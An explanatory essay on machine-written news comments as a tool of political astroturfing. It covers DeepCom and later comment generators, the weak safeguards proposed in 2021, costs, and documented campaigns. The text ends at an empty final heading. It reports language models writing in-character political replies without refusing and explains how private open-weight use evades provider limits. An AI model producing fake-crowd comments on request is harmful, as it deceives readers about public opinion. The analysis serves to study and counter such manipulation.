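# Machine-written news comments as a tool of political manipulation, and how well the proposed safeguards would work

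## How comment-writing programs came to be seen as a political risk

A comment generator is a program that takes a news article and writes a reader comment on it. Computer scientists built the early ones for harmless uses, and these produced only a line or two, such as "It is pretty beautiful" under a piece about an actress's dress. The political worry is that the person or organisation behind a campaign can post a great many machine-written comments under invented names to make one view look far more common than it is. That worry reached a wide public in the autumn of 2019, after researchers at Microsoft and at Beihang University in Beijing published a paper on a program called DeepCom. In 2021 another research group proposed four safeguards that it expected would remove most of the danger.

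### What a comment section seems to show

A comment section is the space below an article, or below the publisher's social media post about it, where readers respond to the article and to one another. Publishers have commercial reasons for wanting one. Subscribers who read and post comments tend to view more articles and come back more often, according to Digiday's *Why The Wall Street Journal limited commenting to paying subscribers*, and readers with that habit are less likely to cancel.

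Comments also cost money to moderate and can embarrass the publisher. By the mid-2010s a dozen sites, including Reuters and NPR, had cut back or closed their comment sections, often because they believed readers preferred to talk on social media (New Public, *Why newsrooms are taking comments seriously again*). A modest revival is now under way, and the Washington Post relaunched commenting for subscribers in late 2024 (Owens, *Media outlets outsourced all their audience engagement to the tech platforms*). According to Techdirt's *Whoops, Websites Realize That Killing Their Comment Sections Was A Mistake* (2026), Facebook comments are full of bots and easier for propagandists to manipulate. A study by a group of European public broadcasters has since supported this claim. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) documented systematic manipulation of the comments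 under the broadcasters' own Facebook and Instagram posts.

Astroturfing is the general name for an organised campaign disguised as the spontaneous opinion of many ordinary people. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and on "grassroots". The New Statesman tentatively credits it to a US senator who in 1985 received a "mountain" of letters that turned out to come from insurance companies. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) counts a campaign as political astroturfing only if it is centrally coordinated and its participants "pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently". It studies a campaign that South Korea's intelligence service ran during a presidential election.

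On that definition, the deception concerns who is speaking and whether they speak separately, though many real people may hold the opinion itself. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) distinguishes the authenticity of the citizens in a campaign from the sincerity of the organisation that sponsors it. A company can hide its funding of real supporters, or it can invent the supporters, and a comment generator is mostly useful for inventing them. Older campaigns needed people to do the writing, and Schoch, Keller and colleagues, in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, include in their definition the incentives that a political actor offers such people. A generator can produce the comments without these participants.

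Readers can mistake a column of comments for a poll of public opinion because most have few other ways to find out what strangers think. In *Assessing the climate of public opinion in the user comments era*, Soffer interviewed 21 Israeli users of news websites and argues that each comment gives a faint, implicit hint about the climate of opinion, while many comments together act as a direct sign of it.

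Comments are not a representative sample of public opinion, because commenters select themselves and one person can comment many times. Friemel and Dötsch (2015), in *Online Reader Comments as Indicator for Perceived Public Opinion*, asked whether comments represent even the readers of the site they appear on. When Hyun, Jung and Seo surveyed 1,315 people in South Korea for *Perceptions of Opinion Climate in Online Comments and Among the General Public*, the comments on the country's two popular news portals, Naver and Daum, took opposite stances towards the same president, so they could not both fairly represent the Korean public.

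In *The role of user comments in estimation of the public opinion climate*, Soffer and Gordoni report an online experiment with 1,510 participants in which negative comments significantly lowered people's estimates of public support for an issue. It made little difference whether the commenters backed up their opinions with personal examples. This suggests that even a short, rather bland machine-written comment can shift readers' estimates of public opinion, as long as it takes the intended side. Soffer and Gordoni themselves warn about deliberate manipulation.

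### The DeepCom paper

*Read, Attend and Comment* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepCom, short for "deep commenter", which consists of two neural networks. One picks out the points in an article that people are likely to talk about, and the other writes a comment on them. A leading conference on language processing had already accepted the paper when the first version went online on 26 September 2019.

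In that version they presented automatic commenting as a useful task that other researchers had neglected. A new website could offer comments before it had any readers to write them, articles that drew little discussion would become more pleasant to read, and chatbots would gain a new skill. They mentioned no malicious use, as The Register's *This won't end well* pointed out. Yet the first two benefits are very close to malicious use, because a comment on an empty page makes the page feel inhabited mainly because the visitor assumes another visitor left it. Vice's *Microsoft Used Machine Learning to Make a Bot That Comments* said more bluntly that the idea was to dupe real people into joining in.

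Critics quickly recognized the risk. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on Twitter that the technique's "main uses seem to be trolling and disinformation". The Register imagined oppressive regimes flooding news sites with propaganda, bots goading people into quarrels, and advertisers posting spam. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's New AI Generates Believable Fake Comments For News Articles* even called it "the new horseman of the AI apocalypse". Whitney Phillips, who studies internet trolls at Syracuse University, explained to Vice how a research team could overlook these risks: "Some risks just don't occur to some people", because they have never had to worry about them.

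The Register was less worried about DeepCom as it then stood, because its comments were tens of words long and seemed too simple to stir up much reaction. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because human readers' comments are short too. By the researchers' count, those in their data averaged 17 words in the Chinese collection and 32 in the English one.

A revised version followed on 1 October. The authors now observed that "people expect comments on news to be made by people", and that people and organisations could therefore use the technique to fake human comments at scale "for purposes of political manipulation or persuasion". They said they intended readers to be told openly that a chatbot had written the comments. They also accepted that systems in real use may need monitoring and post-processing (checking or altering output before anyone sees it). They removed an earlier passage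 about encouraging users to debate with one another.

The order of events is consistent with the outcry having caused the change, but does not prove it. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Register that the September text was "a draft" and that the final version was on its way. Microsoft's web page for *Read, Attend and Comment* dates from 1 October, so it does not show that the ethics passage existed before the complaints. That same day, a blogger writing in Towards Data Science was already describing a lively ethical discussion of the paper (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You Are a Dog, or AI*, 2019).

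The revision did not satisfy Vice, which objected that the authors conceded the risks but gave no plan for avoiding them. That is a bit harsh, since the promise to label comments is at least part of a plan. Vice's better objection is that the promise binds only DeepCom's makers, and somebody else could adapt the code and leave the label off.

Vice first reported that DeepCom's source code was available on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft creates bot that generates fake news comments* made the same claim. Vice corrected this on 7 October. DeepCom had a project page on GitHub, but Microsoft never shared the source code outside the company. (Vice also presented two rather sharp remarks about football rankings as DeepCom's work, though human readers had written them.) Outsiders therefore could not download DeepCom and use it, but they could build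 something like it because the paper explained the method. Other researchers were soon training new comment generators on the same collections of articles.

### The ethics statement of 2021

One of those groups worked at Tsinghua University and Tencent, the Chinese internet company. *Generating Diversified Comments via Reader-Aware Topic Modeling and Saliency Detection* (Wang, Li and Zheng, 2021) describes their program, which was designed to write more varied comments. Earlier programs tended to repeat the same remark. One of them, asked twice for a comment on the actress's dress, produced "I like Jiang Xin" both times. The new program, which learns the different topics that readers bring up, gave five distinct comments on the same article, from "It is good-looking in any clothes" to "Gain weight". Variety is a sensible research goal, but a fake crowd also requires it, since a page of identical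 comments looks like the work of one person.

The paper ends with an ethics statement because its conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had just begun to require every author to describe the work's possible social effects, good and bad. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-chaired the programme, explains the policy in UBC Computer Science's *AI expert examines value of ethical statements* (2021). The conference received 10,000 submissions, and in his view some reviewers clearly paid attention to the new rule while others probably did not. He also thought that predicting how research will affect society is well outside computer scientists' expertise. It would therefore be unfair to read the statement as a finished policy proposal, but it is unusually concrete for a paper on comment generation and includes measures that could be tried.

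Wang and colleagues claim three benefits for comment generators:

- A chatbot could comment on articles that interest its user and so hold a conversation with more substance.
- An online forum could post "enlightening" comments to draw its members into replying.
- A writing assistant could suggest several comments, from which a user picks one and improves it.

The chatbot and the writing assistant can work without fooling anybody. A person who talks to a chatbot can know what it is, and the user of a writing assistant still decides what to say and puts a name to it. The forum, which repeats the idea of the first DeepCom paper, is more awkward because its value depends a good deal on members believing that a fellow member has spoken. Clearly labeled comments might still start a conversation, but Wang and colleagues do not say that the forum would label them. The 2021 statement does not repeat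 the DeepCom researchers' 2019 promise of disclosure.

The risk does appear, in words taken almost directly from the revised DeepCom paper: people and organisations might use the technique at scale to feign human comments for political manipulation or persuasion. Against it the authors propose these safeguards:

1. Market regulators must monitor the organisations or individuals that provide such services to a large number of users.
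2. Those who deploy the systems should limit the subjects they cover and exclude the political domain.
3. Post-processing should filter out some sensitive comments.
4. A cap should apply to how many system calls the program accepts within a short time, so that nobody can abuse it on a massive scale.

They conclude that "reasonable guidance and supervision" can "largely avoid these risks", but offer no evidence for this strong claim. They also leave key terms undefined, including how many users make a large number and what counts as political or sensitive. The safeguards are advice to whoever deploys such a system later. Their own experiments used more than 400,000 training articles from three general news services, and they describe no step to remove political articles.

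Wang and colleagues add two arguments for doing the research at all. They say that studying comment generators helps people detect machine-written spam, and that researchers work on conversation programs and face-generating programs even though these can deceive people too, so "everything has two sides". The second argument is weak because the existence of several risky projects in the field is no reason to be relaxed about any of them.

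The attitude behind it has lasted, however. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025), 23 researchers who work on text-writing programs listed the harms they knew of. These included mass-produced disinformation, and two respondents mentioned bots that pollute online communities. But one saw nothing in the question that was specific to the technology, and another said that people who dislike AI are not forced to use it. Van Miltenburg answers that nearly all of these harms come from other people's use. This is plainly true of fake comments, because people who read them under a news story have not chosen to use the programs that wrote them.

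All four safeguards apply to the comment generator or the company that offers it, and none requires anything of the news site where the comments are posted. The fourth, a limit on system calls, is easily mistaken for a limit on commenting. A system call is a single request to the program for text, so the limit caps how quickly a customer can obtain comments from a provider. It can work only if a provider counts the calls, as with a hosted model, which runs on its provider's own computers. It doesn't restrict an operator who runs a program privately. The publisher would have to impose a separate limit on submissions to cap how many comments an account may post, whether a person or a program wrote them. An operator with many accounts could get around that limit.

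## How a program writes a comment on a news article

Early comment generators learned by imitation, so their makers needed a large collection of articles with readers' comments attached. For *Automatic Article Commenting*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected about 200,000 articles and 4.5 million comments from Tencent News, one of China's most popular news sites. They hoped that automatic comments would draw attention to posts that readers would otherwise overlook. DeepCom and the 2021 program from Tsinghua and Tencent were both trained on this collection.

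Qin and colleagues also had to define a good comment. Earlier research had found that upvotes were a poor measure of quality, so they had professional annotators grade some 43,000 comments from 1 to 5. Under an article about a coming Apple event, "Looking forward to this event!" earns a 3 because it would suit many other articles. A comment recalling that a year of iPhone 5 rumours ended with the iPhone 4S earns a 5. A comment about liking a cat earns a 2 because it is fluent but irrelevant. The human-written comments averaged 3.6, even though the researchers had chosen popular articles and left out the shortest comments, so a program that imitates readers has a fairly modest standard to meet.

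### DeepCom's two networks

Nobody would build a comment generator like DeepCom today, but its design separates two jobs that later programs also have to do: choosing something to comment on, and putting the comment into words. Call the article's title T, its body B and the comment C. Between the article and the comment stands S, a set of "salient spans". These are the stretches of the body, from a single word to a whole sentence, that readers are likely to pick up on. *Read, Attend and Comment* gives the probability of a comment as a product:

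P(C | T, B) = P(S | T, B) · P(C | S, T)

The vertical bar means "given". The reading network computes P(S | T, B), the probability of picking these spans given the title and body. The generation network computes P(C | S, T), the probability of writing this comment given the spans and the title. The product of the two covers only one set of spans. Other sets could lead to the same comment, so the comment's full probability is the sum of these products over every possible S. Training on that sum directly is difficult, so the researchers trained the networks to raise a simpler quantity that never exceeds the sum's logarithm.

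The researchers explain the idea with an article about FIFA's football rankings after the 2018 World Cup. The article reported that France had moved to first place and that FIFA had a new formula for calculating points, and it listed the top ten teams. One reader asked how Brazil could be third if the World Cup counted for so much. Another found it interesting that England ranked above Spain, Portugal and Germany. The two readers commented on different details of the same article.

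To produce the remark about England, DeepCom would first have to select the part of the article that gives England's position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reading network selects that part with a probability of 0.1, and the generation network then produces this exact remark with a probability of 0.001. The probability of reaching the remark by this route is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand. If the reading network had selected the points formula instead, a remark about England would have been much less likely.

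The reading network turns each word of the article's body into a list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers to reflect the other words and the title. For each word, it estimates the probability that an important span of text starts there, and it finds the most likely end for each span it keeps. The generation network writes the comment one word at a time. At each step, it uses the spans, the title and the words written so far to compute a probability for every word in a vocabulary of 30,000.

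Nobody had marked the salient spans in the training articles, so the researchers inferred them from readers' comments. They first counted a phrase as salient if it also appeared in a real comment on the article, and a sentence as salient if a separate program found that it closely matched such a comment. Then they trained both networks together, sampling spans and adjusting the networks according to how well those spans predicted the real comments.

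Selecting spans helped. The spans scored 0.31 against real Tencent comments on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1, while whole articles scored 0.17. When the researchers replaced the reading network with a simple keyword extractor, the overlap between DeepCom's comments and real ones fell from 0.721 to 0.426.

Three native speakers gave DeepCom's comments an average of 3.58 out of 5 on the Tencent articles and 3.35 on a set of Yahoo News articles. The best older program scored 2.57 and 2.86. DeepCom's Tencent score is close to the 3.6 that real comments had received in 2018, but the judges were different people, so this doesn't show that DeepCom wrote as well as readers do. DeepCom also made mistakes that readers rarely make. Under an article about basketball teams signing players, it wrote "the rockets are going to have a lot of fun in this series", although there was no series.

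### Getting different comments on one article

Faking a crowd of commenters requires many comments on the same article, but early programs were bad at writing more than one. After the first, they produced stock phrases such as "Me too." or "I have nothing to comment."

Older programs often produced stock phrases because they normally searched for the comment with the highest overall probability. "Me too." can appear under thousands of unrelated articles, whereas any particular remark about an actress's role in one television drama is rare in the training data, so the program picks the stock phrase. Asking for the five most probable comments doesn't help much, because the other four tend to be small variations on the first. Wang and colleagues noticed that stock phrases even raised the older programs' fluency scores, since a two-word comment leaves little room for grammatical mistakes.

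Their own program got its variety from the readers. It sorted the training comments into "topics" without any human labels, on the assumption that a comment arises in three steps:

p(y, z, c) = p(c) · p(z | c) · p(y | z)

Here c is a topic, z is a list of 64 numbers that summarises a comment's meaning, and y is the set of words in the comment, ignoring their order. The program draws a topic, then a meaning typical of that topic, then words that express the meaning. Training adjusts the topics until the summaries cluster around them and the program can recover each comment's words from its summary. The researchers gave every topic the same starting probability, because otherwise all the comments might have ended up in one topic.

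The program used 100 topics for the Tencent articles. The most common words in one topic were about food and eating, and in another about clothes, legs and faces. A third contained strong reactions, such as "disgusting", "ugly" and "cute", so a topic could be a way of speaking as well as a subject. The program ranks the topics by how well they suit a new article and writes one comment from each of the top five. One of its comments on the actress's dress, "Gain weight", came from the food topic.

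Wang and colleagues measured variety by generating five comments per article and calculating the share of four-word sequences in them that were distinct, a score they call M-Distinct-4. Three raters also scored the program's top comment on 100 articles from each news site for relevance, informativeness and fluency, and the human rating is the average of these scores. The basic program in the comparison also used the article's title and body but had no topics.

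| News site | M-Distinct-4, basic program | M-Distinct-4, with topics | Human rating, basic program | Human rating, with topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 0.054 | 0.112 | 1.95 | 2.45 |
| Yahoo | 0.078 | 0.097 | 2.39 | 2.57 |
| NetEase | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.66 | 2.76 |

On Tencent, the variety of the comments roughly doubled, and nearly all of the increase came from the topics. Without them, the variety score dropped back to 0.060. But the comments were still poor. Their average relevance was 2.02 out of 5, up from 1.22, so comments posted by an operator would often have missed the point of the article.

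An operator who wants a fake crowd to look real needs comments that reach the same conclusion for different reasons and in different voices. If twenty accounts give the same reason in slightly different words, readers may suspect that somebody gave them a text to copy. Under an article about a new road, a convincing set of opponents might include a taxpayer who objects to the cost, a parent worried about traffic, and somebody who just insults the mayor.

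An operator could not tell DeepCom or the topic-based program which side a comment should take, because both worked only from the article's title and body. To get comments favouring one side, the operator would have had to retrain the program on one-sided comments, or generate many comments and discard those that favoured the wrong side.

### General language models

With a general language model, the operator doesn't need a collection of comments or a training run. The model has already learned to write from a huge amount of text of all kinds, and it follows instructions in ordinary language. The operator can give it the article and specify the opinion, the supposed speaker and the length of the comment.

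Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested how well small models on ordinary hardware can write as political characters. He described eight characters, from far left to far right, each with a tone and a manner of speaking. Four models then replied in character to 180 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The replies typically scored between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 for staying in character, and the choice of model made little difference. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

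Those scores should be read with some caution, because one of the four language models under test awarded them and no human rated the replies. The models also often missed the target length of 300 characters. When they answered a post directly, at most a quarter of their replies came within 20% of it. Still, the models needed no special training to write political replies on demand, and their existing training did not make them refuse.

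Machine-written comments still lacked the variety of a real crowd. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) compared people's replies to harmful comments with replies written by language models. Replies from both open and closed models were less varied than the human ones. They were also more patient and friendly, which would look unusual across a whole comment section. Hostile language appeared in about 7% of them, compared with 16% of the human replies.

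Researchers at Oxford and the BBC tackled the sameness directly. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, start from a setting called temperature. A language model picks each next word partly by chance, and a higher temperature gives improbable words a better chance. This makes the output more varied, but it mostly changes the phrasing, and at high settings the text falls apart. Their solution is to split the writing in two. The model first produces an "intent", a few keywords for what the comment will be about, at a high temperature. It then writes the comment from the article and the keywords at a lower one. In symbols, with M for the model, p for the article and instructions, i for the intent and r for the finished comment:

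i ~ M(p), then r ~ M(p, i)

The sign "~" means "drawn at random from". As in DeepCom, the program selects what the comment will be about before writing it. DeepCom could only select parts of the article, whereas an intent can be anything the model generates.

For the test on news, Ahmed and colleagues gathered about 556,000 Reddit comments on 14,000 articles and trained models on them, with and without intents. (The method also works through instructions alone, without this training.) They measured variety by having another language model judge which comments were similar, grouping those together, and computing

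RSE = −Σ (|c| / |G|) · log(|c| / |G|)

where |c| is the number of comments in one group, |G| is the number in the whole set, and the sum runs over all the groups. RSE stands for relaxed semantic entropy. It is 0 if all the comments fall into one group. For fifteen comments it can reach about 2.7, when no two are alike.

One test article was about students who X-rayed a "Fiji Mermaid", a fake sea creature from an old museum collection. Fifteen comments written the ordinary way scored 0.72 for variety, and fifteen written from intents scored 1.95. The two sets were almost equally coherent. A set would score 0.72 if, for example, twelve of its fifteen comments formed one group and the other three each stood alone.

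Yet the ordinary comments don't look that repetitive. They mention a shark, the film *E.T.* and the moon being made of green cheese. The grouping rule may partly explain the mismatch, because if comment A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even when A and C have nothing in common. Some of the comments written from intents also vary in ways that would not help an operator, such as "I'm going to renovate my house into a mermaid." The method probably increases variety, but a reader comparing the two lists might not notice so large a difference.

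The researchers acknowledge that people could use such models to post fake comments and manipulate public opinion. But they think the method "does not fundamentally increase the risk", because the best language models are already so good at writing fake comments.

This argument is convincing for a single comment, but much less so for a crowd. The same researchers developed the method because language models lack "meaningful diversity", which they call a clear limitation. If they are right, existing models were not already good at producing the varied comments that a fake crowd needs and the method supplies.

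Later evidence supports the objection. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by 35 language models with real YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, including more than 500,000 under news videos. A single model without further guidance produced the least varied comments, and changing settings such as temperature barely helped. The comments became clearly more varied when the researchers told the model which point to address or tone to use in each one, which is close to what an intent does. Combining models from different companies mainly widened the range of emotion, humour and tone. Real comments were still the most varied overall.

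In small sets of comments, the guided models matched or beat people for variety, but they fell behind as the sets grew. An operator who wants five comments under each of a thousand articles can therefore match human variety more easily than one who wants a thousand comments under a single article.

The extra risk from *Intent Factored Generation* is probably small, because an operator could instead write out a list of points to make, and Wang and colleagues had published a similar idea four years earlier. The method adds convenience rather than a new ability. Nobody has to think up new points for each article, which helps a campaign that covers a great many of them.

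### Who controls the generator

Whether anybody can stop a model from writing fake comments depends largely on whose computer it runs on. There are three common arrangements.

The user types a request into the provider's own app, and the provider's computers answer it. The provider can see the account, the request and the comment, and can refuse the request, limit the number of requests or close the account. Someone also has to copy and post each comment by hand, which is slow.

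The operator can instead connect other software to a hosted model, so that requests go out automatically and in bulk. The provider still runs the model and can count requests or refuse them. But it may know little about what the software does with the text. Requests for short opinions on news articles could come from a fake-comment campaign, a company testing its spam filter or a university experiment.

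When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine, nobody else can see or limit the requests. The model's maker may have trained it to refuse certain requests before release, but cannot check whether it still refuses them or fix it if it does not. Olejnik argues that small open-weight models suit covert campaigns because an operator who relies on somebody else's computers risks discovery.

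An open-weight model does not have to run on the operator's own machine, though. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used an outside service for all its models, including two open-weight ones that the service offered free of charge. The company running the model can then see and limit the requests, even though the company that made it cannot. An operator who wants to avoid this can download the model and run it themselves.

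In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still somewhat behind the best hosted ones, but this hardly matters for comments of a few dozen words. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had shrunk about tenfold in a year. He also estimated how much computing power past disinformation and fraud campaigns would need if small models produced the material, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer-grade hardware. These estimates don't show that such a campaign would fool anybody, and Puri warns that developers can tune models to do well on tests. But writing a passable news comment is much easier than most of what the tests measure.

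### What a comment costs

A reasonable estimate for the cost of generating a news comment is well below one cent. The closest recent figure comes from research on fraud. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one deceptive email, tailored to its recipient, at $0.002 to $0.004, and at less than a cent even with the most expensive setup. A comment is usually shorter than an email, which lowers the cost, but the model also has to take in the article, and providers charge for input text as well as output.

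*Tailored Truths* (2025) provides figures for comparing the cost of machine-written comments with that of human labour. The researchers had language models debate people, and their most expensive method cost about $0.0045 per debate. They treated one debate as roughly equal to three comments, which makes the cost about $0.0015 per comment. For human labour, they used a report that workers at Russian troll farms, offices where people are paid to write political comments, earned $660 a month for 100 comments a day, or 22 cents per comment over a 30-day month. Ten thousand comments would therefore cost about $2,200 in wages, or $15 from the model. Equating debates with comments is rough, but the model would still be far cheaper even if the conversion were wrong by a factor of ten.

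Prices have also been falling. In early 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $120 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. According to Puri's comparison, its successor GPT-4.1 does similar work for about a fifteenth of that price.

An operator who runs a model privately pays for the machine instead of for each request. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) calculates the cost per request by spreading the price of the hardware over its working life, adding up the costs for the period in question, and dividing by the number of requests the machine handles in that time. The cost of a comment then depends mostly on how busy the machine is. Each comment is much cheaper on a machine that runs around the clock than on one that writes ten comments a day, so private operation favors large campaigns. The calculation excludes the cost of the accounts needed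 to post the comments.

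## How fake comments are made to look like public opinion

A machine-written comment costs a fraction of a cent, but an operator who wants it to pass for public opinion also needs accounts to post from, other comments that agree with it, and good timing. On sites that rank comments by popularity, votes matter too. Journalists or propagandists can then quote the comments elsewhere as evidence of what the public thinks. A text generator can write the comments, but it helps less with the other steps.

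### Copied comments under European news posts

A campaign may not need much original writing. In the European broadcasters' investigation of July 2026, Wackenreuther and colleagues examined at least 17.5 million comments posted from April 2025 to March 2026 on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine public news channels and programmes. Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic, and much of that activity consisted of the same few texts pasted repeatedly.

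The largest network left tens of thousands of comments supporting Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, as protests against the Islamic Republic grew from January 2026. One short appeal, ending "Be the voice of Iran", appeared hundreds of times under the posts of six broadcasters. Commenters on several channels also used the same misspelled hashtag, with a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "Iran". People are unlikely to make that mistake independently, so the commenters probably copied it from a common source. The journalists found traces of the hashtag on Telegram, a messaging app, but not its origin.

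Copying a text doesn't make the commenter fake, however. Most of the broadcasters that found this network judged that the accounts mainly belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora, campaigning together for a cause they believed in. Tagesschau, a German news programme, also noticed a more automated layer of comments, posted minutes apart and nearly all containing the words "King Reza Pahlavi". Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation expert at the University of Toronto, told the Austrian broadcaster ORF that real people largely lead the movement online, alongside some bots and a "gray area" of probably real but highly coordinated accounts. So most of the biggest network in the investigation was probably not astroturfing, although readers could still have overestimated how independently its members were writing.

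The network on the other side was much more obviously fake. On 24 January 2026, more than 200 accounts left the same sentence under one Tagesschau post, hoping that every demonstrator in Iran would be "harshly punished". More than 190 of these comments arrived within one minute. The accounts were new, had posted little before, and showed signs of being in India, which fits a commercial service that sells comments and likes.

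A more alarming text appeared on 2 March, days after the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. It called on Muslims everywhere to take violent revenge on the West. Under one post by ZDFheute, another German news outlet, 153 of the 414 comments (37%) were copies of it. Tagesschau found more than 50 copies under one of its posts. In both places, most arrived within a minute.

In July 2025, during a border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand, a campaign on France 24's Facebook page blamed Thailand for the fighting. Around 100 of its accounts had the same creation date, and about 1,000 of the 7,000 comments appeared less than five seconds apart. Many of the accounts followed a page affiliated with Cambodia's ruling party, but the journalists could not establish a direct link. On one of ORF's Instagram accounts, a network of more than 180 bots first criticized Israel's military action in Gaza,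 then shifted over several weeks to antisemitic hate speech that is illegal in Austria.

Wackenreuther and colleagues did not identify the sponsor of any of these political campaigns. They came closest in the ORF case, where they followed the bots to the profile of an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency. It remained unclear who had paid for the antisemitic comments.

Even the largest network posted only tens of thousands of the 17.5 million comments, or less than 1%. The fakes were conspicuous because they were concentrated under particular posts. Repeated wording and sudden bursts are the easiest signs of coordination to spot, so a campaign that wrote a different comment each time and posted at an ordinary pace could have escaped notice. The broadcasters' moderation systems had also blocked some offensive comments before the count. The investigation is therefore good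 evidence that copying is common, but rather weak evidence that machine-written comments are rare.

### Accounts

A sock puppet is an account that appears to belong to an independent person but is run by someone who also controls other accounts. The number of sock puppets an operator needs depends on the site.

Some newspaper websites have let users switch identities before each comment, so a single person could use one account to write a whole column of comments that seemed to come from different readers. Cardiff University's *How a Kremlin-Linked Influence Operation is Systematically Manipulating Western Media* (2021) examined pro-Russian comments under articles in the Western press. One account had changed its name 549 times and its location 69 times since the previous June. The researchers also tested sign-up at several outlets in different countries and found nothing to prevent or detect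 a foreign state operator.

Social media companies make this harder, so operators there create or buy accounts in bulk. A language model can supply the new accounts with names, biographies and pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign of Chinese origin, nicknamed "Uncle Spam", that used ChatGPT to make logos for invented American military veterans.

But a model can't give an account a history or friends. In "High Five", a Philippine campaign described in the same report, the Facebook accounts typically had no friends, and the TikTok accounts had at most ten followers. Anyone who clicked on one of these accounts would have had good reason to doubt it was real. Most people reading a comment section presumably don't click, so even accounts this unconvincing can be worth using.

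Followers matter much more where an account has to find its own audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who had ChatGPT write seven short posts in a single request. OpenAI later found six of them on X under six different names. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts in response to the same request, so the writing is unlikely to explain the gap.

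By commenting under a news article, even a brand-new account can reach all of the publisher's readers who scroll that far down the page. This makes comment sections attractive to operators who have plenty of text but no following.

### Texts

Copying is enough to produce posts in large numbers. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts that surfaced among Japanese posts on X. They found 734,173 accounts that mostly posted wordings shared by several accounts and repeated by at least one of them. Between May 2024 and March 2026, these accounts produced about 495 million such posts, very few of them political.

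Copying can get accounts suspended, though. When the researchers checked, X had suspended about 97% of those accounts, compared with 22% in a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so the repeated text may not have been the cause every time. Still, an operator who has paid for accounts has an obvious reason to vary the comments.

Language models help most at this stage. The "High Five" operators first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for large batches of comments on each theme, typically no more than ten words long. Comment generators in the research literature work in the same two steps, selecting the content before generating the text. Most of the High Five comments praised President Marcos or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte, whom some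 comments nicknamed "Princess Fiona".

Translation may help operators even more than variety does. A Chinese, Russian or Iranian operator no longer needs staff who can write like native speakers of the target's language. In another campaign, which OpenAI attributes to a likely Iranian group, the operators wrote their requests in Persian and received comments in English and Spanish. They then posted the comments from accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela, on subjects such as Scottish independence.

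A model also makes it easy to argue both sides. "Uncle Spam" wrote posts for and against American tariffs, often in the same session. OpenAI thinks the purpose was to deepen existing divisions. An operator with that aim can succeed by provoking arguments, without making either side look like the majority.

### Timing and placement

Early comments can set the tone for later ones. The Cardiff researchers found that pro-Russian accounts often posted near the start of a discussion, and describe this as an attempt to "frame and prime" the rest. A generator is useful here because it can produce a comment about the article within seconds of publication, while a person has to read the article first. A ready-made slogan can be posted just as fast, but it may look out of place.

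Operators can also stage a conversation. According to Cardiff University, a NATO research centre saw this in comments on the 2014 crisis in Ukraine. One troll posted something provocative and waited for a reader to object. If nobody did, other trolls replied with clumsy opposition or exaggerated agreement until a real person joined in. The trolls then steered the discussion away from the article and towards a quarrel. In a Chinese campaign that OpenAI calls "Sneer Review", one account posted a comment and several others replied, and ChatGPT wrote all the comments. Language models suit this work well because each reply has to fit the one before.

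A text generator can't correct bad scheduling. If 190 accounts comment in the same minute, the burst looks suspicious even if every comment is original. Fluent writing also can't make up for posting a comment in the wrong place. In a campaign over the arrest in Argentina of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader, the operators were angry about an article in Rolling Stone Argentina. They posted their complaints under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music, where one reply read "eh????"

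### Votes

On many sites, readers can vote on comments, and the most popular rise to the top. A few hundred votes for one comment may achieve more than a few hundred extra comments, most of which would appear far down the page. Voting involves no writing, so text generators don't help with it.

South Korea's Druking affair is the best-known case. In April 2018 it emerged that ardent supporters of President Moon Jae-in had been rigging comments on Naver, the news portal. Their leader, a popular blogger known as Druking, ran the scheme from the office of a sham publishing company in Paju. The group used a macro program, which carries out a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes automatically and could add many comments and likes in a few seconds. The special prosecutor who investigated the affair put the number of manipulations at about 88 million. The courts sentenced a provincial governor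 to two years in prison for his part in it, and Naver tightened its limits on commenting.

The scheme did not require artificial intelligence. An operator with enough accounts and a program that automates voting can find an existing comment that supports their position and vote it up. The comment may be sincere and only the votes fake, in which case no analysis of its wording will reveal the manipulation.

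The Cardiff researchers suspected something similar at the Daily Mail. Pro-Russian comments there repeatedly received more up-votes than comments by normal users, which is odd for a right-leaning British newspaper whose readers mostly hold other views. The votes also came in faster. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers could not see who had voted, and some pro-Russian comments were heavily down-voted.

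### Quoting the comments as public opinion

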